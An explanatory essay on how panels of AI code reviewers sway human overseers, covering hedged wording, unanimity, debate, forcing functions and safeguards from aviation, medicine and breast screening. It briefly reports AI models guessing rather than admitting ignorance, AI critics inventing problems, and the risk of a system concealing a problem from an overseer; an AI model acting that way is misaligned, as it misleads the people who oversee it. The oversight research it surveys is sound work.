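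Small differences in an AI adviser's wording can change how much people rely on it. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) had 404 people answer medical questions, some of them with help from a fictional AI search engine. When the AI introduced its answers with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with it less and answered more accurately, apparently because they followed fewer of its wrong answers, though they still followed some. An impersonal phrase such as "It's not clear, but" had weaker effects that weren't statistically significant.

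Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, found that people relied heavily on AI answers whether or not the wording expressed certainty. Together with the results on hedged answers, this suggests that people treat a plain statement much like a confident one and become cautious mainly when they see an explicit warning. An interface that shortens "probably safe, but I couldn't see the server configuration" to "safe" would therefore remove the words that might have helped the engineer most.

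The length of an explanation can have a similar effect. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025) found that people overestimated the accuracy of the models' normal answers. Longer explanations made people more confident in an answer even when they didn't make it more accurate. When the researchers adjusted the wording to reflect the model's internal confidence, people judged its accuracy better.

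These studies mostly involved laypeople, so it's unclear how far their results apply to specialists. *Augmentation or erosion?* says it is plausible that fluent, assured language makes clinicians more likely to accept wrong advice, but the clinical studies it covered hadn't tested this directly. Herdagdelen and colleagues didn't test it either, since they varied what the agent favoured but not how sure it sounded.

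### How often leading models guess

The models in these experiments are out of date, but current ones still often answer when they don't know. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures this with AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge. Among the questions that a model fails to answer correctly, the firm counts how often the model gave a wrong answer instead of admitting that it didn't know, and calls this the hallucination rate. It published the figure for OpenAI's model in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) and the others in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026).

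A model's guesses make its other answers less trustworthy because users can't tell which answers are guesses. The last column below shows how often each model's answers would be right if it knew the answers to 60 out of 100 questions. The 60 is invented, and it is the same for every model to isolate the effect of guessing.

| Model | Guesses when it doesn't know | Answers that would be right |
|---|---|---|
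| GPT-6.2 Astra, maximum effort | 59% | 72% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum effort | 50% | 75% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high effort | 11% | 93% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% | 97% |

So if the models knew equally much, an answer from the last would deserve far more weight than one from the first. Their knowledge differs, however, so this isn't a ranking of their accuracy. The test also records only whether a model answers, not how sure it sounds, and a model could in principle flag its guesses. A model's behaviour on factual questions may not carry over to code review.

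Still, these differences matter when choosing a panel. None of the engineer's three reviewers had information on whether the shop's servers shared a queue. A reviewer that noted this would have broken the panel's unanimity and shown her exactly what to check, while one that assumed an answer would have made the panel look stronger even though it lacked the information it needed.

### Confidence combined with unanimity

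No published experiment seems to have varied both how sure AI advisers sound and whether they agree. Tsuchiya and Baba varied agreement but not confidence, and Kim, Liao and colleagues varied confidence but used only one AI system. Gor and colleagues showed the quiz teams their AI partners' confidence scores but controlled neither the scores nor how often the partners agreed. We therefore don't know whether people can resist a unanimous panel more easily when it hedges than when it sounds certain, or whether unanimity is so persuasive that tone hardly matters.

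The earlier example gives a standard for judging people's reactions. It assumes reviewers that are right 80% of the time when they sound sure and 50% when they hedge. The table shows how sure the engineer should be that the change is unsafe after they call it safe:

| Reviewers who disagree with her | All sound sure | All hedge |
|---|---|---|
| One | 50% | 80% |
| Three, with independent errors | 6% | 80% |
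| Three that always err together | 50% | 80% |

If AI reviewers are no more accurate than a coin flip, their agreement should never change an overseer's judgment, however many of them agree. If people give in to three hedging reviewers much more often than to one, they are responding to the number of reviewers and ignoring how little evidence each one provides. If they give in to three confident reviewers just as often when the reviewers share their errors as when they don't, they are counting the same evidence three times.

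An experiment could test this by having specialists record a first answer, then showing them the same wrong verdicts from one adviser or three, in confident or hedged wording. It would also need cases where the advisers are right, to show whether hedged wording also makes specialists keep more of their mistaken objections.

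## Ways of presenting AI advice that help correct dissent survive

An organisation can decide which parts of its AI reviewers' advice overseers see, and when, even if it can't make the reviewers more accurate. Researchers have tested several such designs, mostly with a single AI adviser. Designs that raise relative self-reliance (RSR, how often people keep a correct answer when the AI is wrong) often lower relative AI reliance (RAIR, how often people switch from a wrong answer when the AI is right).

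### Answering before seeing the advice

The simplest safeguard is to hide the AI verdicts until the overseer has recorded her own. The engineer would have to mark the refund change as safe or unsafe before seeing the three AI replies. Her answer would then be independent of theirs, as the odds calculation requires, and the company would have a record of any objection she later dropped.

But people often drop an objection even after recording it. All of Tsuchiya and Baba's participants answered first, and they still gave up between 58% and 79% of their correct answers when a panel of three unanimously contradicted them. In the trial by Herdagdelen and colleagues, analysts who had already stated a preference switched in 60% of cases when the agent argued for the other option. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) asked 68 people to judge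 claims about COVID-19, first alone and then after hearing from AI. When people were right at first and a single AI argued for the wrong answer, they kept their answer in only 49% of sessions.

People seem to stick to a first answer mainly when they are sure of it. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) analysed 206 disagreements between 27 participants and an AI system. The more confident people were in their first answer, the less likely they were to adopt the AI's (odds ratio 0.58), even after the analysis allowed for who was right. The engineer has only a suspicion, so writing it down would do little to keep her from giving in. A colleague who was sure of a mistaken objection would probably keep it.

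The main drawback of answering first is that people then seldom give way to correct advice. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) compared two procedures across ten datasets. In one, people answered, saw the AI's advice and could change their answers. In the other, the person and the AI answered separately, and a second person settled any disagreement. When the AI was right, the second procedure gave the correct answer 10.4 percentage points more often, because people in the first usually kept their wrong answers. They were better at rejecting wrong advice, but wrong advice was much less common.

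### Making people wait, ask or reflect

Answering first is one of several designs that researchers call cognitive forcing functions, which interrupt quick reactions so that people think more carefully. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, where examples include checklists and "diagnostic time-outs".

In the best-known test with AI advice, *To Trust or to Think* (2021), 199 people looked at photographs of meals, tried to pick the ingredient highest in carbohydrates, and chose a replacement. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to answer first, click a button to request the advice, or wait 30 seconds for it. These three forcing designs had similar effects, so the table combines them and covers only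 the choice of which ingredient to remove.

| | No AI | Immediate advice | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Right overall | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Forcing more than tripled the share of correct answers when the AI was wrong, but people still did much worse on those questions than people who had no AI. The AI was right on three-quarters of the questions, and the overall figures imply that people answered about 72% of those correctly with immediate advice and 67% with forcing. That loss of about five points nearly cancels out the 19-point gain on the questions the AI got wrong, because the questions it got right were three times as common.

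Later tests have been less encouraging. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes a study with 373 participants in which three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from AI advice on whether psychiatric patients might become violent. The designs were least effective for people who don't enjoy demanding thinking. *Who Does What?* (2026) cites research in which forcing made people defer to AI more, and warns of alert fatigue, in which physicians who see too many warnings stop paying attention to them. An engineer who has to pass a reflection prompt on every change may likewise soon click through it without thinking.

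A pause probably helps most when the overseer can use it to check the AI's answer. *AI Watchdog* also describes five studies, with 731 participants in total, in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the task alone. This suggests that a 30-second delay would help the engineer less than a button that sends two refund requests to two servers at once, though the studies didn't involve code review or panels of AI systems.

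### An AI told to disagree

In Tsuchiya and Baba's experiment, one dissenting adviser helped people keep correct answers but lowered RAIR by 22 to 44 points in panels of three. Those advisers dissented because their predictions differed, so a company that wants dissent on every case has to instruct an AI system to provide it.

An objection from a reviewer told to object shouldn't count as a vote. A reviewer that objects to every change objects equally often to safe and unsafe ones, so its verdict is no evidence of whether a change is safe. If three independent reviewers have lowered the engineer's confidence to 24%, as in the earlier example, a fourth told to object should leave it at 24% unless it gives her a reason she hadn't considered. If it discovers that the shop runs on several servers, that fact should outweigh all three favourable verdicts.

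*Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested AI dissent in 24 groups of four. Each group had three "seniors" and one "junior", whose roles led them to prefer different options when choosing a team leader or a contractor. In some discussions, a language model posted arguments against the majority's view. In others, the junior could also send it private messages, which it rephrased and posted as its own. The table shows the juniors' average ratings.

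| Junior's rating | No AI | AI argues against the majority | AI also relays the junior's views |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychological safety | 4.25 | 4.08 | 3.17 |
| Feeling marginalised | 3.46 | 2.92 | 4.42 |
| Satisfaction with the process | 3.79 | 4.92 | 2.92 |

Juniors were more satisfied when the AI argued against the majority, and one said, "I felt like I wasn't the only one who stood out". But they didn't gain much more influence, as the groups' final decisions still matched the seniors' preferences about 80% of the time. An earlier test of a similar system, *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025), also found that juniors felt less isolated, although the slight rise in their psychological safety wasn't statistically significant.

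In *Amplifying Minority Voices* (Lee and Kim, 2025), juniors felt less safe when an AI relayed their objections, because they watched the seniors ignore the ideas it posted for them. The paper had proposed relaying as a way to protect people from the consequences of dissent. "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it," one senior said. If the engineer's objection reached her manager only as an AI comment, the manager might ignore it too.

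These groups had one AI system and a human majority, whereas the engineer faces a majority of AI systems. The tasks also had no correct answer, so RSR and RAIR can't be calculated. The seniors' comments show that people may discount dissent because it comes from an AI. Nemeth's experiments suggest that they would also discount it because someone assigned it, since human devil's advocates prompted less original thinking than sincere dissenters with the same arguments. No experiment seems to have given overseers the same AI objection and told only some of them that the AI was assigned to object.

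Companies therefore have to decide whether to tell overseers that an AI is required to object. Overseers who know may ignore a good point, while those who don't may treat the objection as an independent judgement. An AI that has to object will also raise false alarms. According to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), critiques written by AI have helped people find flaws in summaries and code, but the AI sometimes invented problems.

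One untested compromise is to ask the AI what would have to be true for the change to be unsafe. It could answer that two refunds might go through if the shop had more than one queue. The engineer could then check how many queues the shop has, and the AI wouldn't have to pretend to consider the change unsafe.

### Showing the case for each answer

An AI system can also present the evidence for and against each possible answer without giving its own verdict. *Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI* (Yin, Miller and colleagues, 2026) calls this evaluative AI. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) gives the example of a system that examines a skin lesion. It rules out unlikely conditions, lists several plausible ones, such as melanoma and basal cell carcinoma, and shows the doctor the evidence for and against each. The system doesn't recommend a diagnosis, so the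 doctor has none to defer to.

Giving people evidence for and against an answer has not done well in experiments. In *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024), people who received such evidence made no better decisions than people who had other kinds of AI support or none. Participants who received explanations of any kind also took longer.

*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) compared recommendations with evidence alone among 290 people who judged whether a theme was present. It measured how well people could tell cases with the theme from cases without it, and separately how readily they answered "present". The designs differed more in bias than in performance. The distinction matters for oversight because two overseers with the same accuracy can differ in how readily they approve a change.

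Showing people two answers from an AI can raise their accuracy without clearly helping them catch its mistakes. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) selected questions on which GPT-5-mini was least confident and showed people its two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. Accuracy rose from 28.4% without help to 38.3%, about the same as the AI alone (37.7%). It rose by 17.4 points on questions the AI got right, but by only 5.3 points on those it got wrong, and the smaller increase was not statistically significant. The experiment compared this design with no assistance rather than with a single recommendation, so it can't show whether the second answer made people more willing to reject the first.

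Xu and colleagues also tried splitting each question into smaller ones and asking people to answer those on which the AI was unsure. This raised accuracy by 10 to 25 points on three sets of questions but had no effect on three tests of detecting deception. They suspect that the smaller questions covered what a conversation was about, not whether the AI was being deceptive. An overseer who answers only the questions an AI system chooses for her could miss a problem that the system has overlooked or concealed.

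Each of these tests used only one AI system. Yin and colleagues propose a version in which several models contribute evidence and argue about it, but their position paper doesn't test the idea on overseers.

### Asking questions instead of giving verdicts

A question such as "What happens if the two requests reach different servers?" would probably lead the engineer to the fault without telling her what to conclude. *Is That Clear?* (2026) cites research in which questions that made people reason about an AI's answer helped them recognise flawed claims. It also cites a study in which showing sources helped people reject wrong answers, though both sources and explanations made them less willing to ask follow-up questions.

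Questions can also undermine a correct judgement. *Exploring the Potential of Metacognitive Support Agents for Human-AI Co-Creation* (2025) describes people who designed a mechanical part while an AI agent questioned them. One participant had correctly specified the forces on the part, but when the agent asked what would happen if this setup were wrong, the participant began to doubt it and changed it for the worse. Another had made a mistaken assumption and became more convinced of it after explaining it to the agent.

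These two cases show that questions can produce both of the errors that matter here, giving up a correct answer and keeping a wrong one, but two cases can't show how often questions do harm. The risk is probably greatest when a question implies a mistake without offering new information. An engineer who hears "Are you sure?" from three AI reviewers may feel much the same pressure as if all three had contradicted her.

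### Debate before a human judge

In an AI debate, two systems argue for opposite answers and a person decides between them. Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for one answer and the person can question it. The researchers assign the consultant's answer, so it has to argue for the wrong one about half the time.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with 507 people on unfamiliar scientific and technological topics. One question was whether American policy in the 1970s had restricted an existing market for supersonic aircraft or only supported exploratory research. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated over three turns of at most 100 words each. Each participant chose an answer before and after reading the debate.

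Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among people who read a debate and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% among people who had a consultant. This is weaker evidence for debate than it looks, because the debate group started ten points lower and so had more room to improve. The debate group did finish nine points ahead, but judging from the percentages, the two groups had only about 90 and 80 people, so a gap of that size could easily be due to chance.

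Several judges who voted separately after the debate were more accurate than one judge. Weighting their votes by confidence gave 65.3% accuracy, compared with 45.8% before the debate. Discussing the question with one another after reading the debate did not improve accuracy further. In another version, people discussed the question with two AI systems that had to take opposite sides. Accuracy rose only from 54.3% to 57.1%, and the increase may be due to chance.

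Rahman and colleagues provide clearer evidence on whether debate protects correct answers. Their 68 participants, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half sceptical, judged claims in 448 debates and 448 consultancies. GPT-4o played both debaters and the consultant. Participants' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with a consultant.

The next table compares debate with the consultancies in which the AI argued against the participant's first answer. The debate figures are calculated from the shares of people who changed their answers.

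| | One AI arguing against the person | Two AIs arguing opposite sides |
|---|---|---|
| Kept a correct first answer | 49% | 85% |
| Corrected a wrong first answer | 75% | 45% |

Debate protected correct answers much better, but it also left more mistakes uncorrected. People who are wrong need to hear the case against their view, and in a debate they also hear a capable AI defend it. The comparison is rough because the first column covers only disagreements and the second covers every debate.

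The value of this exchange depends on how reliable the lone adviser would be. Participants were right in 84% of sessions when the consultant argued for the correct answer and in 37% when it argued for the wrong one. If they reacted the same way to an adviser that was right 80% of the time, they would be right 0.8 × 84% + 0.2 × 37% = 75% of the time, compared with 70% with debate. The adviser would have to be right more than about 70% of the time for participants to do better than they did with debate.

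Debate therefore looks most useful when advisers may be unreliable or deceptive, or when losing a correct objection does much more harm than keeping a wrong one. It could lower accuracy on routine decisions with a good adviser. This calculation assumes that people don't trust an adviser more after seeing that it is usually right. If they do, the break-even point would probably change.

Earlier experiments also favoured debate over consultancy. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reports that judges were less accurate than in debate when they had a consultant that had to be wrong half the time. When the consultants were human, judges often made mistakes because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence, something an opponent in a debate has a reason to point out.

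However, *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) objects that most positive findings come from experiments in which the debaters could quote a text that the judge couldn't read. Carro and colleagues note that when debaters had no such advantage, debate didn't consistently beat judges who answered the question themselves. The engineer can read the code, so a debate about its contents might add little. She lacks the list of servers, and two AI systems that also lack it could debate at length without mentioning it.

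In a debate, the engineer also loses whatever she could have learned from the reviewers' own verdicts. The three AI reviewers each tried to judge whether the refund change was safe, so their agreement is some evidence that it is. Debaters argue for assigned sides, so when one of them calls the change unsafe, that gives her no reason to think so. One debater will always argue for her position, but she has to decide by the quality of the arguments.

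A company could show an overseer both a debate and a panel's independent verdicts, for example by holding the debate first and revealing the verdicts afterwards. None of these experiments compared a debate with a unanimous panel or combined the two, so it's unclear whether the debate would still help her keep a correct answer once she saw three verdicts against it.

### Showing how independent the verdicts are

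When three copies of one model disagree with an overseer, they can look like three sources of evidence even when they are little more than one. An interface could merge them into a single line, such as "Model A, three runs: safe". Suppose an engineer is 80% sure that the refund change is unsafe. Three copies of model A then call it safe, and a different model, B, calls it unsafe. Each is right 70% of the time. If the engineer treats the four answers as independent, her confidence that the change is unsafe should fall to about 42%. If she counts the three copies as one source, A and B cancel out and she should stay at 80%.

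- If she counts four independent votes, two of the votes against her remain after B cancels one. Her odds fall to 4 × (0.3 / 0.7)² = 0.73, so she should be 42% sure.
- If the copies always make the same mistakes, A and B cancel out and she should remain 80% sure.

In practice, copies of a model don't always make the same mistakes, so the right figure is in between. Different models can also share errors, so an organisation should decide which verdicts to merge by how often the models have made the same mistakes, rather than by their names.

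How merging copies affects overseers appears to be untested, but Mishra and colleagues tested something similar in a used-car experiment. People who didn't see that the partial verdicts agreed rejected more of the wrong advice but also followed less of the correct advice. Merging verdicts may therefore involve the same trade-off as the other designs. The experiment excluded car dealers and professional appraisers, so the result may not apply to experts.

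Carro and colleagues found another reason to be wary of agreement among copies of one model. They prompted AI judges with true or false background beliefs, then had them read a debate and discuss it. In panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges in the minority gave up a correct answer 16.5% of the time and a wrong one 8.6% of the time. In panels of different models, they gave up a correct answer 11.1% of the time and a wrong one 27.8% of the time. When copies of one model agree after a discussion, their agreement may mostly reflect which view had more supporters at the start.

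Only verdicts should be merged, not reasons. If one copy of model A notices that nobody has checked the number of servers, the engineer needs to see that comment even if the other two copies missed it. Tsuchiya and Baba similarly recommend highlighting minority views and arranging conflicting reasons so that people can compare them easily. They warn that filtering out too much disagreement could increase over-reliance.

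Another possibility is to hide the vote count until the overseer has read the reasons. The engineer would first read the three reviewers' findings, note whether any of them answers her concern about simultaneous requests, and then learn that all three had called the change safe. This might stop the number of reviewers from making weak reasons seem stronger, but that is an inference from the research on unanimity and delayed advice and has not been tested.

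Reading the reasons is not enough on its own. Tsuchiya and Baba's participants had to pay attention to each explanation, and unanimous panels still swayed them. But they saw each prediction with its explanation, so they could count how many AIs agreed. To hide that count, the interface would have to present findings without verdicts.

Researchers could adapt the method in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), in which an assistant argues against the correct answer each participant was most confident in. Participants were 95% confident in these answers on average, so few can have been lucky guesses. Researchers could use several assistants and tell some people how many disagree with them before showing the assistants' reasons, and tell others afterwards.

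Overseers should still see how many of the AI reviewers agree before they make a final decision. If the reviewers really are independent, their agreement may be better evidence than any reason they give, and an engineer who never saw it would keep more of her mistaken objections.

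## Rules and tests that protect an overseer's objection

How a company presents AI verdicts affects whether an overseer objects, but its rules determine what happens when she does. If the engineer has to persuade her manager to delay the refund change, three favourable AI reviews will probably outweigh her suspicion. But she only has to be worried enough to object if her objection alone delays the change. Researchers have hardly tested such rules with AI panels, so most of the evidence comes from cockpits, hospitals and airport security.

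### A single objection that pauses the action

According to Premium on Safety (2020), airline crews typically learn that either pilot can call a go-around, which means breaking off a landing and climbing away for another attempt. Either pilot can do so until the aircraft deploys its thrust reversers, which slow it down after touchdown, and the junior pilot doesn't have to persuade the captain first.

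A right to stop achieves little if people don't use it. Airlines typically require pilots to abandon a landing and go around when the approach is unstable, for example because the aircraft is too fast. The Flight Safety Foundation's *Foundation Releases Go-Around Execution and Decision-Making Project Final Report* (2017) estimates that about 4% of approaches are unstable and that pilots break off only about 3% of those. The figures don't show how often a pilot wanted to go around but kept quiet, and crews may have continued because they had learned that most unstable approaches end well.

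*Development of Possible Go-Around Criteria for Transport Aircraft* cites a study of aircraft that ran off the runway, which found that a go-around (abandoning the landing and climbing away) could have prevented 83% of these accidents. The paper also infers that go-arounds could prevent 54% of all accidents, but that figure seems to come from applying the 83% to every accident during approach and landing, so the true share is probably lower. Crews are also more likely to lose control of the aircraft during a go-around, according to a working paper from ICAO, the United Nations aviation agency.

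Pausing a software change is usually safer than aborting a landing, and its main drawback is delay. In the earlier example, an unsafe change takes ten hours to repair and a pause delays the work by one hour. If a check during the pause finds a real fault half the time, and the engineer's probability that the change is unsafe is *p*, a pause saves *p* × 0.5 × 10 hours of repair on average. It is therefore worth the one-hour delay when *p* is above 20%. After three independent reviewers disagree with her, she should be 24% sure that the change is unsafe, so she should pause it even while believing that it is probably safe.

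About three in four such pauses would delay a safe change, and if a company counts those as mistakes, its overseers will soon stop pausing anything. If a delay would do more harm than an unsafe change, as might be the case with an urgent security fix, no degree of suspicion justifies the pause.

Virginia Mason Medical Center, a hospital in Seattle, went further by requiring any employee who sees a danger to a patient to halt the work and report it, which starts an investigation (*Alert system helps stop error before it harms*, 2009). Managers worried that staff would stop the work too often, and one recalls in Virginia Mason Institute's *Safety Crusade* the fear "that we would never get the line started again". The hospital's chief insisted on the system anyway and had executives, not supervisors, respond to the reports. The hospital reported excellent results, but it assessed them itself,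 without a comparison group.

A duty to stop a change may suit the engineer better than a right to stop it. If the rules require her to hold any change that removes a lock from a payment function, she doesn't have to present the delay as her own judgement against that of three AI reviewers.

### Making someone answer the objection

An objection can fail to prevent an accident even when someone voices it. Noort, Reader and Gillespie (2021), in *Safety voice and safety listening during aviation accidents*, analysed cockpit recordings from 172 accidents and found that the crew had raised safety concerns in all but two. The study covered only flights that ended in accidents, so it leaves out every objection that prevented one and can't show how often speaking up works.

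*Safety Listening in High‐Risk Situations* (Pandolfo, Reader and Gillespie, 2025) describes a 2017 near miss that resembles the engineer's problem. An Air Canada crew was cleared to land on a runway but had lined up with a taxiway where four aircraft were waiting. The crew saw lights and asked the controller to confirm the clearance. The controller correctly replied that nobody else was on the runway, and the crew accepted the answer. Then a pilot on another aircraft saw where the Air Canada plane was heading and said so over the radio, and the controller ordered a go-around.

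The controller's answer was correct but didn't explain the lights. The three AI reviewers' observations about the refund change are likewise true but don't establish what happens when two requests reach different servers. A useful rule would require whoever overrides an objection to answer the specific concern in writing, and saying that all three reviewers consider the change safe wouldn't count as an answer.

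Pandolfo and colleagues point out that a good listener may have to reject a suggestion, such as a junior doctor's wrong diagnosis. They analysed 45 conversations that took place before crashes and near misses, and distinguished responses that engage with a concern from those that dismiss it or only pretend to consider it. A company could use the same distinction to judge how managers handle objections, whether or not the objections turn out to be right.

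Training people to speak up has had mixed results. Anaesthetists sometimes learn the two-challenge rule, which is to raise a concern again if it gets no adequate answer, before taking it further. *Trade-offs between voice and silence* reports that teaching the rule to trainee anaesthetists made them challenge other doctors more often and more effectively in simulated operations. However, according to *A systematic review exploring the content and outcomes of interventions*, the researchers had told participants they would have chances to practise speaking up.

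*Improving Anesthesiologists’ Ability to Speak Up in the Operating Room* (Raemer and colleagues, 2016) reports a randomised trial with fully qualified anaesthetists. Thirty-five took a 50-minute workshop before a simulated operation and 36 took it afterwards. During the simulation they had three chances to object, one each to a surgeon, a nurse and a fellow anaesthetist, and the workshop made no significant difference on any of them. Uncertainty about the issue was among the obstacles that participants mentioned most often, and a second opinion was among the things that helped. A colleague might be able to supply facts about the case that an overseer lacks, which a workshop can't do.

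Airlines have trained crews in teamwork since the early 1980s. Noort and colleagues found that speaking up and listening changed over the decades, but only in cultures less accepting of differences in power. A company with a strict hierarchy may therefore benefit less from such training, although it probably needs it more.

### A second reader who hasn't seen the first verdict

A company could send disputed changes to a second engineer who hasn't seen the AI verdicts. Suppose this colleague is right 80% of the time and makes errors independently of everyone else. After three independent AI reviewers disagree with the first engineer, she is 24% sure that the change is unsafe. Her confidence rises to 56% if the colleague also considers it unsafe and falls to 7% if the colleague considers it safe. A colleague who had seen the three verdicts and followed them would add almost no information.

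Breast screening provides the best evidence on hiding earlier verdicts. In England, two readers examine each woman's mammograms and decide whether to recall her for more tests. If they disagree, a third reader or a group decides (arbitration). In *Optimising breast cancer screening reading*, Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues (2021) used data on 1.1 million women to compare centres and sessions where the second reader could see the first reader's decision with those where the second reader couldn't.

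| | Second reader could see the first decision | Second reader couldn't |
|---|---|---|
| Readers disagreed, all women | 3.37% | 3.57% |
| Readers disagreed when the first wanted a recall | 33.0% | 38.6% |
| Women recalled after arbitration | 4.16% | 3.96% |
| Recalled women who had cancer | 20.6% | 22.1% |
| Cancers found among all women screened | 0.86% | 0.88% |

Second readers disagreed more often with a first reader's decision to recall a woman when they couldn't see that decision. Hiding it sent only two more women in every thousand to arbitration, and slightly fewer women were recalled unnecessarily. The difference in cancers found wasn't statistically significant. The comparison is imperfect because first readers also recalled fewer women at centres where their decisions were hidden. The second reading hadn't happened yet and couldn't have influenced them, so the centres themselves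 must have differed.

The influence ran in only one direction. When the first reader saw nothing wrong, second readers recalled about 2.3% of women at a first screening, whether or not they knew the first reader's decision. This is only partly encouraging for the engineer, who faces three all-clears and no alarms. Readers pass about 95% of women, so one more all-clear gives a second reader very little information. Three AI reviewers who each explain why a suspicious change is safe are likely to have more influence.

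A company should hide both the engineer's objection and the AI verdicts from the second reviewer. A reviewer who receives only disputed changes will know that someone objected. Mixing in some undisputed changes would prevent this but would require extra reviews.

The second reader of a mammogram needs to be unable to see the first reader's decision. *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Staff and colleagues, 2023) studied a Scottish service where the first decision was hidden unless the second reader chose to see it. Second readers agreed more often with first readers who were more experienced than they were. The researchers didn't know who had looked, and they found no significant link between agreement and the number of cancers detected. More disagreement did create more work, since a pair of readers with low agreement (0.4 on a scale where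 1 is perfect) sent 36 more cases per thousand to arbitration than a pair with high agreement (0.8).

Without arbitration, a second reader raises more false alarms. *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* covers 99,013 mammograms that two readers examined independently. The first readers made 2,928 recalls and found 616 cancers. The second readers added 612 recalls and found another 82 cancers, or between six and seven false alarms per extra cancer, compared with fewer than four per cancer for the first readers. The added recalls were less precise because the first readers had already caught the clearer cases. A person who checks changes that an AI panel has passed is in the same position, so a low success rate doesn't show that her objections are careless.

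### Objections recorded in private

The English screening software shows the word "Entered" in place of a reader's opinion. A company could do the same with an overseer's verdict, so that her colleagues know she has reviewed the change but not what she concluded. This would reduce the social pressure on her, although people still conform somewhat when they answer in private.

A private record doesn't stop anything by itself. *South Korean Nurses' Experiences of Speaking up for Patient Safety* found that nurses relied mainly on the official reporting system and seldom objected directly. A report can help a hospital prevent later mistakes, but a nurse who files one instead of speaking up may leave the current patient in danger. The engineer's private objection should therefore automatically hold the change and send it to the second reviewer. Her manager could learn who objected after the review,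 which would keep her accountable without making her argue her case first.

### When a dissenting AI voice pays

A company could also make sure that one AI reviewer always supports the overseer's side. Whether this raises accuracy depends on how often the panel is right when she disagrees with it. Call that share *q*. RAIR is how often she accepts a correct verdict and RSR is how often she resists a wrong one, so:

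accuracy in disagreements = *q* × RAIR + (1 − *q*) × RSR

A dissenting voice raises RSR and lowers RAIR. It improves accuracy only when *q* < *G* / (*G* + *L*), where *G* is the gain in RSR and *L* is the loss in RAIR. The next table applies this threshold to the three-adviser panels of Tsuchiya and Baba. The last column multiplies *G* by ten, to reflect an assumption that giving up a correct objection is ten times as harmful as keeping a wrong one.

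| Task | Gain in RSR | Loss in RAIR | Dissent pays if *q* is below | Same, with the tenfold cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 39 points | 44 points | 0.47 | 0.90 |
| Reoffending | 33 points | 23 points | 0.59 | 0.93 |
| Dating | 33 points | 22 points | 0.60 | 0.94 |

If dropping a correct objection does as much harm as keeping a mistaken one, a company should add dissent only when its panel is wrong in about half or more of its disagreements with the overseer. Few companies would keep such a panel. If dropping a correct objection does much more harm, adding dissent can be worthwhile even when the panel is usually right.

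This depends heavily on the work. If the three recent models that Hossain and colleagues tested all disagreed with the engineer on the safety dataset, she would still be 56% sure of her answer, so *q* is 0.44 and dissent is worthwhile on all three sets of rates. On the other benchmark, she would be only 17% sure, so *q* is 0.83. Dissent is then worthwhile only if a lost objection does at least three to six times as much harm as a stubborn one, depending on the task.

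These thresholds are rough, because Tsuchiya and Baba didn't assign unanimous and split panels at random. The used-car experiment by Mishra and colleagues, which showed or hid agreement on the same cases, gives a similar result. Its figures imply that hiding the agreement improves accuracy only if the AI is right less than 58% of the time. This threshold applies to the AI's accuracy on all cases, not just disagreements, because the participants gave no first answers.

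The calculation also treats *q* as the same with and without the dissenter. That is reasonable if the reviewer was instructed to object, because its objection is then no evidence about the change. But if the reviewer dissents because it reached a different conclusion, the majority is less likely to be right, and a company that hides the dissent to raise RAIR also hides evidence that the majority may be wrong.

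### Testing overseers with planted cases

A company can't calculate any of this without knowing its overseers' RSR, which is hard to measure from ordinary work. A good panel of AI reviewers rarely makes a unanimous mistake, and when an overseer gives in to one, it may go unnoticed. To measure RSR, the company could plant cases in which every AI reviewer is wrong and the correct answer is known.

Airports have done something similar for years. Their X-ray machines occasionally insert the image of a bomb, gun or knife into the picture of a passenger's bag, a method called threat image projection. The screener presses a button if she suspects a threat, and the machine immediately shows whether it had inserted one. This measures screeners' performance and also makes them see threats more often, which helps because people are worse at spotting things they rarely see. Overseers may likewise struggle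 to spot the errors of an AI panel that is nearly always right.

Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (2025), analysed 1.2 million planted images that 728 screeners at a European airport saw over four years, along with 1,184 covert tests in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through security. Screeners who detected more of the planted images also did better on the covert tests, with about one and a half times the odds of passing for a detection rate one standard deviation higher.

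However, the planted images were easier to catch than the real items. Screeners caught 79% of the items in covert tests and a higher share of the planted images. Planted cases may therefore be better for comparing overseers than for estimating how many real faults they would catch.

One reason is that some planted images look fake. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025) found in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* that about one in six had a visible flaw, such as a bomb lying at an odd angle to everything around it. The effect was small, as they estimate that without these flaws screeners would have missed 12.8% of the planted threats instead of 11.7%.

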